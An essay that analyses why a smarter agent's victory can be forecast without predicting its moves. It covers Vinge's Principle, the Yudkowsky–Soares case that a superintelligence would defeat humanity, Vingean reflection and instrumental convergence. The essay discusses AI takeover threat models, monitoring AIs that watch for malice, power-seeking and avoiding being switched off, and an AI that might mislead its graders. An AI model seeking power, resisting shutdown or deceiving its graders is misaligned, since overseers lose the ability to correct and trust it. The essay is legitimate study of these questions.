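# Predicting the outcome but not the moves of a smarter adversary

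## The argument and its five premises

Some writers on AI risk argue that humanity should expect to lose a conflict with an AI much smarter than any human, even though nobody can say how the AI would win. They usually compare this to chess, where an amateur playing a strong engine cannot predict its next move but can be nearly sure of losing.

The amateur has good grounds for that confidence. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal uses Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, to estimate that an amateur would win about one game in 500 against a master and one in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. titotal calls such estimates crude for very large rating gaps, and says the real odds would depend more on factors such as whether Carlsen was drunk. TechSpot puts Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points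 above Carlsen's peak.

A chess engine is a program that searches through possible continuations from a position, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move with the best prospects. It is a simple example of an agent, which is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some result, such as a person, company or army. Saying that an engine "wants" something doesn't imply that it has feelings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that the chess engine Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

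A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Stockfish, a chess engine, is not one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a top engine might do on the board but knows that it will not knock over the board. Stockfish can surprise an opponent only with its chess moves, a limit that a superintelligence would not have. Even within chess, Stockfish is not better than people at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which the engine overvalues extra material that never leads to a win. It still beats every human over a whole game, so a prediction that a player will win can be correct even if that player has some blind spots.

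### Where the idea came from

The idea predates any program that could beat a champion. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that learning machines might develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers", a line that Yampolskiy (2019) quotes at the start of *Unpredictability of AI*. The better-known source is a rejection letter to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell answered: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down once a story reaches a mind greater than its author's. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, opens with his account.

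This led to Vinge's Principle, which holds that you cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a domain, because you could then copy it and perform as well as it does. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could foresee each of Deep Blue's moves could play them and be just as strong. Its programmers therefore had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a program that played better than they did. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

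The proof covers only exact and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy grants that people may still guess better than chance, and Arbital allows an exception for domains so simple and closed that the weaker side may already know the best play. For example, a careful child can draw against any machine at noughts and crosses.

Vinge's Principle also gives no reason to expect the smarter side to win. Vinge drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it, and wrote of science-fiction authors who felt "an opaque wall across the future". Others thought he had gone too far, and Yampolskiy collects some of their replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, was fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics at least exclude some futures. These are outcome-level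 predictions, forecasts of how things end but not of the actions that lead there. Campbell's objection was about move-level prediction, a forecast of the particular actions an agent will take.

In one of two 2008 blog posts on the subject, Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes", a phrase that Yampolskiy quotes. The other post, which the site Read the Sequences carries as *Belief in Intelligence*, gives an example without an opponent. A friend offers to drive you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at each crossing, but you can be confident of reaching the airport. You need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city, but you do not need to know where in the city the drive begins.

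Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, which means being less sure of a smarter agent's exact actions but more sure of their result. A reasoner can hold both attitudes at once because no real reasoner can work out everything that guesses about single moves imply for a whole game. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has used a version of the argument in which an amateur plays a grandmaster.

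The 2025 book opens by dividing forecasts into easy and hard calls. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes its examples. Nobody knows which numbers you will choose for tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but you will not win. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will end up in a glass of hot water, but the cube will melt. In Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but a hard call how it would do so. Their best guess is technology that humans did not know was possible, just as the Aztecs did not know guns were possible. Quirk's list of the book's easy calls includes "Stockfish will beat you in chess". It also includes the prediction that Vesna Vulović would die in a plane crash in 1972, which was wrong because she survived.

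Quirk complains that the physics examples give the forecast about AI an unearned "natural law" degree of confidence. That seems right, and the physics and chess examples also differ in kind. An ice cube melts because nearly every path its molecules could take ends in water. Stockfish wins because, out of a vast number of possible games, it picks ones that end in its victory. So the chess forecast, unlike the ice-cube forecast, depends on facts about the player and the game.

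### The argument in steps

Those facts make up five premises.

1. Goal: we know what the agent is after.
2. Conflict: we stand in its way.
3. Skill: it is far better than us at the kinds of thinking the contest calls for.
4. Room: the contest is one that skill can decide.
5. Position: the agent's start is not hopeless.

The argument's conclusion is that people should expect the smarter side to win, whether or not they can name any of its moves. Many who accept this forecast also infer from it that a detailed account of how an AI would take over is unnecessary. This stronger conclusion is the no-story claim.

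In chess, all five premises need almost no argument. The rules fix the goal and make one side's win the other's loss, ratings measure skill, nobody has come close to exhausting the game's possibilities, and both sides start with equal pieces. With a superintelligence, someone has to argue for each premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that developers will not be able to foresee what a superintelligence will want, and compare the problem to that of aliens trying, millions of years ago, to predict the human taste for ice cream. They therefore cannot claim to know its goal as one knows that Stockfish aims for checkmate. They can still rely on a weaker premise, usually called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different aims need similar means, such as energy and materials. In Arbital's example, someone who found superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that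 they carried electrical power efficiently, without any idea what the power was for. This premise is informative, but less so than knowing the goal, because it indicates what a superintelligence would gather but not what it would build.

The case for conflict follows from there, since humans use the same energy and materials. According to the publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that put them in conflict with people. But opposed interests do not always lead to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, in which fighting harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. War then happens only if something keeps them from settling. Goldstein argues that two standard obstacles are especially likely between AIs and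 humans. Each side may misjudge the other's strength, and neither may be able to trust the other to keep a deal. But he considers AI with broadly human abilities, while the argument concerns superintelligence. The more lopsided the expected war, the less the weaker side can demand in a settlement, so even peace with a superintelligence might leave humans little better off than defeat.

Chapter 6 of the book relies on neither of these premises. Its easy call is that a superintelligence *could* defeat humanity, which depends only on skill, room and position. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could win but is "less persuaded" that it would choose to try.

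Most of the dispute about skill concerns whom the AI would be playing against. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that an amateur can hold an engine to about even chances by running a second copy of the engine and playing its moves. By analogy, people under attack could consult other AI models, so the relevant gap would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. Kraus adds that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those other systems on the human side. If they are right, the AI models people consult may help the attacker.

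The premise about room is harder to settle because complexity can either help or hinder the smarter side. A domain with too many options for the weaker side to enumerate gives a smarter agent space for plans that the weaker side would never think of. But Understanding AI's essay argues that living organisms, battles and elections may be too complex for anyone to foresee, in which case the smarter side would also have to run slow experiments and suffer surprises. A chess engine can look many moves ahead because the rules are simple and nothing is hidden, neither of which is true of war. To defeat the premise, the critic needs a strong version of this point, since an agent can win without perfect foresight if it copes with surprise much better than its opponent.

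Another premise concerns the starting position. The same essay notes that chess players begin with equal forces, while a rogue AI would begin with "a massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies. Several precautions that Kraus discusses would increase that disadvantage: tighter security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), stricter controls at biology laboratories, and cheaper AI systems that watch the powerful ones for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares devote much of their effort to this premise. Their online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the chapter's questions, including how an AI "stuck inside a computer" could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead.

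The argument needs all five premises to hold. If someone gave each premise a probability of 90 per cent, assuming the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 59 per cent. That is alarming, but far below an amateur's confidence of losing to Stockfish. It is also not the chance that humanity loses, because people could lose by a route the argument leaves out, and the smarter side could have all five advantages and still fail.

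### Why the no-story claim needs more

An amateur who doubts that Stockfish will win can look at its record and does not need a list of its moves. That forecast needs no story of how the win happens because other evidence already supports every premise. Where such evidence is missing, a story may have to supply some of it. For example, a sceptic might doubt the premise about position because they think software without hands or money could never get started. Describing one workable route from a data centre to real power would answer that doubt, but repeating that smarter players win would not. So the claim that the forecast needs no story holds for people who already accept the premises about room and position, which are two of the premises critics contest most.

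Whether a forecast of the outcome is enough also depends on its purpose. An estimate of who would win may be enough to decide whether to let anyone build a superintelligence, but choosing which defences to build requires some idea of the moves. Kraus uses Yudkowsky and Soares's extinction scenario for this second purpose, treating its obstacles as places where people could make a takeover harder. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the scenario as one possibility among many, and Quirk worries that readers who find fault with its details will think they have refuted their book's thesis.

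Two objections are more fundamental than a dispute over any single premise. The first is that an argument that does not specify a mechanism gives critics nothing definite to check. The second is that people who cannot foresee how a smarter agent would win may be equally unable to foresee what would stop it.

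## Why the moves can be uncertain while the result is not

An amateur can have good reason to expect to lose a chess game to a much stronger player without knowing which moves will be played. The moves determine the result, but probability theory explains how someone can be less uncertain about the result than about the moves.

### Who can predict the moves

The case for Vinge's Principle is that anyone who knew all of Deep Blue's moves in advance could play them and be just as strong. Arbital's separate entry, *Vinge's Principle*, makes an exception for simple domains and also limits the claim to predictions the weaker side makes "without machine aid".

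A reader commenting under the entry asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its computations on paper. In principle, a person could. But if a program examines a million positions per second and a person needs ten seconds for each, reproducing one second of the program's thinking would take about 116 days without sleep. The reader concludes that Vinge's Principle may hold for Deep Blue only under time limits, depending on how one defines intelligence. That seems right, but most contests have time limits, and an opponent can't use a prediction that comes months after the move.

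A predictor can also get around the limit with more computing power. An amateur who plays the moves of a second copy of the engine still fits the principle, because the amateur and the copy together are as strong as the engine. The relevant comparison is between the engine and the predictor with all of the predictor's tools.

Some single moves are also easy to predict. If an engine is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can name it. A beginner might guess a good share of an engine's moves this way and still lose because of the others. So the principle limits how well a weaker player can predict a whole game, even if many of the individual guesses are correct.

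A forecaster can also know something about a move without being able to name it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an AI "weakly predictable" if an observer can show that it prefers some option to at least one other. The preference must hold under every model of the agent that fits its past behaviour. An amateur can usually predict a chess engine this well, for example by ruling out moves that give away its queen for nothing.

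### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vinge's Principle explains why the amateur can't predict the moves, but not why the amateur can be confident about the result. Arbital uses a thought experiment to explain how both can be true. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. Even if you know nothing about chess, you can give each of 20 legal moves 5 per cent, and over many such turns, the moves you gave 5 per cent will be played 5 per cent of the time. Forecasters call such probabilities well calibrated.

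An imaginary second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities you gave to Deep Blue's moves. If you gave a move a 5 per cent chance, RandomBlue plays it 5 per cent of the time. Your forecast of the next move in any position is therefore the same for both players. But you would expect Deep Blue to crush you. You would expect to beat RandomBlue, because all of its chess knowledge came from you and it often doesn't play the move you think is best.

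For an ideal reasoner, this pair of expectations would be a contradiction. The probability of a whole game follows from the probabilities of its moves:

P(game) = P(first move) × P(second move, given the first) × P(third move, given the first two) × …

A player's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of all the games it wins. Two players with the same move probabilities in every position therefore have the same chance of beating you, if you reply to them in the same way.

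No human can do that sum, because there are too many possible games. Your opinion about the result comes from other evidence, such as Deep Blue's record and the fact that its programmers built it to search for winning positions. You can hold both opinions because you lack logical omniscience, the idealised ability to see every consequence of what you believe.

Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners can work out everything that follows from what they know. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this assumption with a box that contains a complicated Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Under the standard theory, someone who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows which chute the ball will come out of, but a real person could have the full blueprint and still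 not know.

Chess is like the box. The rules and the position determine which moves keep a win, but you can know both without knowing which moves those are. A logically omniscient observer would know, so it would never assign probability to losing moves when forecasting a strong player.

### Ten positions with three moves each

A small example shows where the confidence about the result comes from. Suppose a player has a winning position, and ten times during the rest of the game you see three plausible moves. Each time, exactly one move keeps the win and the other two lose it permanently. You cannot tell which move keeps the win, so you give each a probability of one third.

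There are 3^10, or 59,049, ways to choose ten times among three moves, and only one of these sequences keeps the win throughout. You think all the sequences are equally likely, so your uncertainty about the moves is about 15.8 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A player who chooses at random has a 1 in 59,049 chance of keeping the win. A player who finds the right move 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 99 per cent chance, so your uncertainty about the result is less than a tenth of a bit. The table gives the same calculation for other players.

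| How often the player finds the right move | Your forecast for each of the three moves | Chance of keeping the win all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Never (it is trying to lose) | One third | 0 |
| One time in three (random) | One third | 1 in 59,049 |
| 90% | One third | 35% |
| 99% | One third | 90% |
| 99.9% | One third | 99% |

The middle column is the same in every row. You have no idea which move is right, so learning that a player is good at finding the right move gives you no reason to favour any of the three. Your prediction of the move is therefore compatible with every result from certain failure to near-certain success. The rows differ in how you believe the player's choices relate to the facts of the position. You believe that the strong player will choose whichever move is right, but you don't believe this about the random player.

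The table also shows that the result can be forecast confidently only if the player is very reliable. A player who finds the right move nine times out of ten would usually fail to get through all ten positions. Real games are often more forgiving, since a weak opponent may not notice a mistake or know how to punish it. An engine can beat an amateur despite errors that would lose the game against another engine.

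The LessWrong post *vingean agency* describes the same situation using Bob and Alice. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more, and that she will pursue her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He cannot predict her actions. Assuming he knows her goals, he can narrow his expectations only by asking what would be good or bad for them. If Bob became smarter than Alice, he would no longer need to reason this way, because he could work out what she would do. In the chess example, if you studied the ten positions until you could see the right moves, you could forecast the strong player's moves almost as confidently as the result.

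Bob's assumption that Alice knows everything he knows is a strong one. It is safe in chess, where both players see the whole board, but in other settings a very intelligent agent may lack facts that its opponents have. One commenter on the post notes that even an arbitrarily intelligent AI with no outside information should struggle to infer certain things people know. If the right move depended on such a fact, the AI would belong in a lower row of the table, however well it reasoned.

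The theory behind this example also has a gap. I treated each of the three moves as possibly the right one, although the rules of chess already make two of them wrong. MIRI's agenda calls such cases "logically impossible" possibilities, and raises the questions of what they are and how a reasoner should assign probabilities to them. Dividing the probability equally among three moves is easy, but the general problem is hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that no computable set of probabilities can be fully consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If a reasoner starts with inconsistent probabilities and corrects them each time it proves something new, its beliefs swing back and forth without settling. Garrabrant and colleagues made an early attempt at a better method in 2016, with their work on "logical induction". People reason under Vingean uncertainty all the time, for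 instance whenever they hire an expert, but nobody had a complete theory of how they should do it.

### Learning from a surprising move

Arbital's rule is that a surprising move by Deep Blue should make you expect a worse result for yourself, while a surprising move by RandomBlue should make you expect a better one.

Suppose you are playing a chess engine that can either make a quiet move, after which each side wins half the time, or sacrifice its queen. You think there is a 5 per cent chance that the sacrifice forces a win, and that otherwise it loses. The engine judges the sacrifice perfectly, so it will play it only if it works. You therefore expect the engine to sacrifice its queen with 5 per cent probability, and put its overall chance of winning at 52.5 per cent. If it then makes the sacrifice, your estimate of its chance of winning rises to 100 per cent.

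RandomBlue also sacrifices its queen 5 per cent of the time, but it does so whether or not the sacrifice works. After a sacrifice, its chance of winning falls from about 48 per cent to 5 per cent.

When the engine sacrifices its queen, you learn that it rated the sacrifice above every other move, including the quiet one you expected. The quiet move may have been worse than you thought, but since the sacrifice looked bad and still beat the alternatives, it was probably much better than it looked. If the engine plays the quiet move instead, you can conclude that the sacrifice does not work. Similarly, if Bob knows that Alice wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left.

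Arbital's rule depends on the opponent rarely making mistakes. If a player misjudges the queen sacrifice one time in a hundred, playing it when it fails or avoiding it when it works, its chance of winning after making the sacrifice is about 84 per cent, which is still bad news for you. If it misjudges the sacrifice one time in ten, the chance is only about 32 per cent, lower than before the move. So a baffling move should worry you if the player is strong and encourage you if the player is middling. You can't tell which reaction is right without knowing how good the player is, so strange behaviour from an unfamiliar agent is not by itself a sign of brilliance.

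### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

In Yampolskiy's proof, a person who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is, which by definition no person can be. The first step works only if the predictions arrive in time. The person with pencil and paper would eventually work out every one of Deep Blue's moves, but would still lose on the clock. The second step assumes that the person makes the predictions without help, since someone could also match an engine's moves by running a copy of it. With these conditions added, the argument seems sound, but it shows only that a person would fail to predict some of the superintelligence's decisions, not how many or whether they would be the important ones. Someone could predict nine of the ten moves in the chess example and miss the last without contradicting the proof.

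Unpredictability is weak evidence of skill, though Yampolskiy suggests estimating the amount of surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. RandomBlue is a counterexample, because its moves are exactly as hard for you to predict as Deep Blue's and it has no more skill than you do. In the table, your uncertainty about the moves stays at 15.8 bits whether the player finds the right one 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent of the time. Yampolskiy himself quotes an Arbital passage about an AI that searches options humans have trouble with. Such an AI's strategies could be unpredictable even if it were less competent than a human overall.

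Yampolskiy further concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This assumes that nobody can guarantee anything about an agent's behaviour without predicting its particular actions. But programmers can prove that a chess program will only ever make legal moves, without knowing which moves it will make. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that limits such proofs. It rules out any single method that could decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. Someone can still write a particular program so that its behaviour is provable. Absolute safety may be impossible for other reasons, such as mistakes about the physical world, but the unpredictability proof does not establish that.

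### Reasoning about whatever action it takes

The proof about legal moves establishes a statement about every action an agent might take. Researchers at MIRI used statements of this kind to study how an agent could decide whether to build a successor smarter than itself. The agent has to approve the successor's design without knowing all of the successor's actions. MIRI's agenda points out that if the agent could check what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter.

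*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, gave this kind of reasoning its name. *Embedded Agency* observes that on a trip to a new city, you might plan your driving route in advance but not each step you will take on foot, because you trust your future self to work out the details. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know what those thoughts will be, but would not bother with them if they were going to be directed at losing.

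The standard theory of rational choice handles these cases badly. In that theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result by the agent's own goals. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper, this framework does not reflect that an agent must reason abstractly about smarter successors. The problem is again logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent sees every consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* explains that for such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing exactly what its future self will do.

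*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a formal model in which each agent has a default action for every situation and a clever component, called the suggester, that looks for improvements. The agent does not fully trust the suggester, so the suggester must submit each proposed action with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default.

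Now suppose that an agent is considering a successor with the same design. It wants to establish the following:

For every observation o: EU(o, π(o)) ≥ EU(o, d(o))

Here EU stands for expected utility, π(o) is the action the successor will take after observing o, and d(o) is its default action. The agent does not need to work out π(o) for any observation. Either the successor takes the default action, and the two sides are equal, or it takes an action that came with a valid proof, and the left side is at least as large. If the new default is also no worse than the old one, the agent can approve the successor. In this argument, the successor's actions appear only "inside quantifiers", as Vinge's Principle requires. A quantifier is a logical term such as "for every", and the agent reasons about whatever action the successor takes.

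The second case assumes that whatever the successor can prove is true. If the successor uses the same system of logic as the agent, the agent has to assume that its own system proves only true things, which implies that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the assumption as an axiom makes the system inconsistent, so that it can prove anything. Without the assumption, the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe successor. MIRI's researchers called this problem the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

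In one partial solution that Fallenstein and Soares describe, the agent could begin with a strong system of logic that trusts a slightly weaker one, which trusts a weaker one still. If there are seven steps down to the weakest, the agent can rewrite itself only seven times. They think it is more promising to let the agent build successors indefinitely but trust their proofs only for certain kinds of statement, such as that the AI does not destroy the world before some given time.

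The practical value of this work remains uncertain. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results up to 2019 covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good-enough result rather than the best one. In 2016, a reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wrote of one proof-based project that it was "hard to predict how far these methods can go" in practice. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, and sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. Partly because of recent progress in language models, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* argues for letting systems modify themselves only if each change comes with a proof. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) reports that language models now routinely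 rewrite the software scaffolding around their own agents, which makes the question less hypothetical.

The formal work also shows how predicting a result without predicting the moves can go wrong. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it decides to wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox, and note that a system that reasoned with probabilities ran into it in almost the same form.

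The agent is sure of the result without knowing when or how it will happen, but it is wrong. At each step, it is confident only because it expects to be confident at the next. An amateur's confidence that Stockfish will win does not have this flaw, because it is based on games that Stockfish has already won.

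## Predicting an agent from its goals

An amateur who expects Stockfish to win assumes that Stockfish is trying to win. People rarely mention this assumption because the rules of chess make it obvious. But an equally strong engine that tried to lose would find clever ways to get checkmated, so skill alone isn't enough to predict the result. When no rulebook specifies an AI's goal, someone has to work out that goal to predict the outcome.

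### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three methods, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

From the physical stance, you predict what a machine will do by applying the laws of nature to its actual state. This would work in principle, but you would have to trace the electricity through every circuit. From the design stance, you assume the machine works as its designers intended, and follow its program. From the intentional stance, you treat the machine as a rational agent. You decide what its goals are and what information it has, work out the best move given both, and predict that move.

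People switch between these methods all the time. You use the physical stance to predict that a branch will break under snow, and the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring. You use the intentional stance to predict which way a mouse will go when it can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another.

The design stance fails when the machine breaks down, because it assumes that every part does its job. The physical stance can handle breakdowns, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to apply it to a whole game. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, which left only the intentional stance. A player could refuse to use it, he wrote, but would have to accept being checkmated.

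The intentional stance assumes that the machine chooses well, so it fails where the machine has a weakness. If an engine has a blind spot, you will predict the good move that it misses. Dennett lists three further difficulties: you may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, its goals may not single out one best move, or you may be worse than the machine at finding the best move. The last is close to Vinge's Principle.

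A decade later, Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) explained why the method is useful despite these difficulties. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and even a weak player can rule out most of the others. Similarly, nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but someone who knows the trader may be confident that he won't buy utilities today. Dennett counts this lack of detail as a strength, because a forecast that doesn't specify how an agent will act remains correct if the agent has to act differently.

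He illustrates this with a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. They both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after calculating what happens at every junction on the way, including a collision that the driver avoids by braking. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who had never heard of goals.

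### What skill adds to a known goal

The passenger in Yudkowsky's airport example makes the same kind of forecast. In the essay, available on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky contrasts it with astronomy, where predicting a planet's position means calculating forward step by step from where it is now. The passenger skips those steps by relying on the friend's goal.

Yudkowsky also imagines Kasparov playing a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. As with Deep Blue and RandomBlue, his best guess at the next move would be the same for either player. His belief that Kasparov is stronger is a prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won. He can predict this because he knows that Kasparov wants to win.

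Doubt about the goal limits how confident such a forecast can be. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that your friend is driving you to the airport, and otherwise suspect a surprise party across town. If your friend gets lost on one trip in 20, your chance of reaching the airport is about 86 per cent. If your friend never gets lost, it rises only to 90 per cent, because a perfect driver would also reach the party if that were the plan.

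### Working out a goal from behaviour

If nobody tells you the destination, you can try to infer it from the turns. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described how people might do this in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, a 2009 paper. Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goal would make them sensible, using Bayes' rule:

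P(goal, given the actions) ∝ P(actions, given the goal) × P(goal)

In one set of experiments, people watched a figure move through a simple maze and judged which of several places it was heading for. A model that assumed the figure was moving more or less efficiently towards its goal came close to people's judgements.

Suppose you think your driver is equally likely to be heading for the airport or the railway station. At the next junction, a driver going to the airport would turn left 90 per cent of the time, and one going to the station 30 per cent of the time. If the car turns left, the airport becomes 75 per cent likely. After a second left turn at a similar junction, it becomes 90 per cent likely.

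These numbers depend on the assumption that the driver usually takes sensible turns. If you thought the driver confused left with right, the same two turns would suggest that the driver was heading to the station. Dennett noticed that we work out what an agent believes partly from what it wants, and what it wants partly from what it believes. We therefore need some independent fact to start from.

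Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 how serious the problem is, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of two things, a set of preferences and a planner that turns preferences into actions. Many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. For a chess engine that wins all its games, the pairs include:

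- an engine that wants to win and picks the best move for its goal
- an engine that wants to lose and always picks the worst move for its goal
- an engine that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce those moves.

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which pair of goals and way of reasoning an agent has, because different pairs can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest pair, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't solve this problem, because the absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible one. The observer has to add assumptions about how the agent reasons that don't come from its behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other without noticing, mostly by supposing that others think roughly as they do.

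All three engines play the same moves, so the goal you attribute to an engine hardly matters for prediction as long as the engine stays the same. It matters when you ask what a much better reasoner with the same goal would do. The engine that wants to win would keep winning, while the one that wants to lose would start losing. Anyone who studies today's AI systems to forecast what a superintelligence would do is making this kind of inference.

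Different goals can plausibly produce the same behaviour, although an engine that always plays the worst move for its own goal is far-fetched. An AI system might give helpful answers because it wants to help people, or because it wants high marks from whoever is grading it. Systems with these two goals would behave alike as long as the graders could recognise every bad answer. They might behave very differently if they became good enough to mislead the graders.

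In chess, the rules are the independent fact that breaks the circle. For living things, Dennett relies on natural selection. He argues that explorers who found strange creatures on a distant planet could assume that the creatures acted in ways that generally helped them survive and reproduce, and use this to work out their beliefs and desires. For people, he suggests starting with familiar desires such as survival, food and comfort, and asking for a special explanation of anything bizarre.

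An AI's training provides similar but weaker evidence of its goals. Developers adjust a model until it behaves in ways that score well, so they know what they rewarded, but not which goal the model will pursue in situations where the reward no longer applies.

### Being surer of means than of ends

The usual response to uncertainty about an agent's goals is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals need similar means. If so, a forecaster can skip the hardest step, working out what the agent wants. Arbital notes that we may be more sure of a smart agent's strategies than of its goals.

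Suppose an AI has one of five goals that you think are equally likely, and four of them require a lot of electricity. You can be only 20 per cent sure which goal it has, but you can be 80 per cent sure that it will want a lot of electricity.

An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes smarter, develops better technology and acquires resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later popularised a list of such means.

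Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They showed that in certain simplified worlds, the best plan for most possible goals keeps many options open. For example, an agent might have to choose between letting someone switch it off, which leads to a single final state, and staying on, which lets it choose among nine others. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the one it wants most, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will want to stay on.

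The main objection is that the agents we build will not have goals drawn at random from all possible goals, and that even if they did, the result would be weaker than it looks. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the second point in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but he found no similar general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. He concluded that these results support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weakly at best.

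The objection also has a practical side, since a means can be useful without being worth the effort or risk of getting it. More money would help with almost any errand, but few people would rob a bank to get it.

Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that their argument doesn't depend on goals being chosen at random. Companies build AI agents to finish difficult tasks, and more information, access and computing power help with most difficult tasks. Gallow did find a tendency to favor options that leave more choices later, which gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then have no further choices.

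I think this reply shows what an agent will tend to do, but not how far it will go. An AI that only has to finish a report by Tuesday has some reason to keep running until Tuesday, but no obvious reason to seize a power station. The argument about superintelligence works only if the goal is also large enough, or the risk of taking what the AI needs small enough, to make conflict with humans worthwhile. This leaves open whether our ignorance of the goal should reassure us.

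### How steadily language models pursue goals

All of this assumes that the agent has a fixed goal. Some language models fit this assumption poorly, since they may lose track of a task or abandon it halfway. Two studies from 2025 measured this in different ways.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues asked how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. A model can fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. The researchers therefore separately tested the abilities that a task required, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan. They estimated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance.

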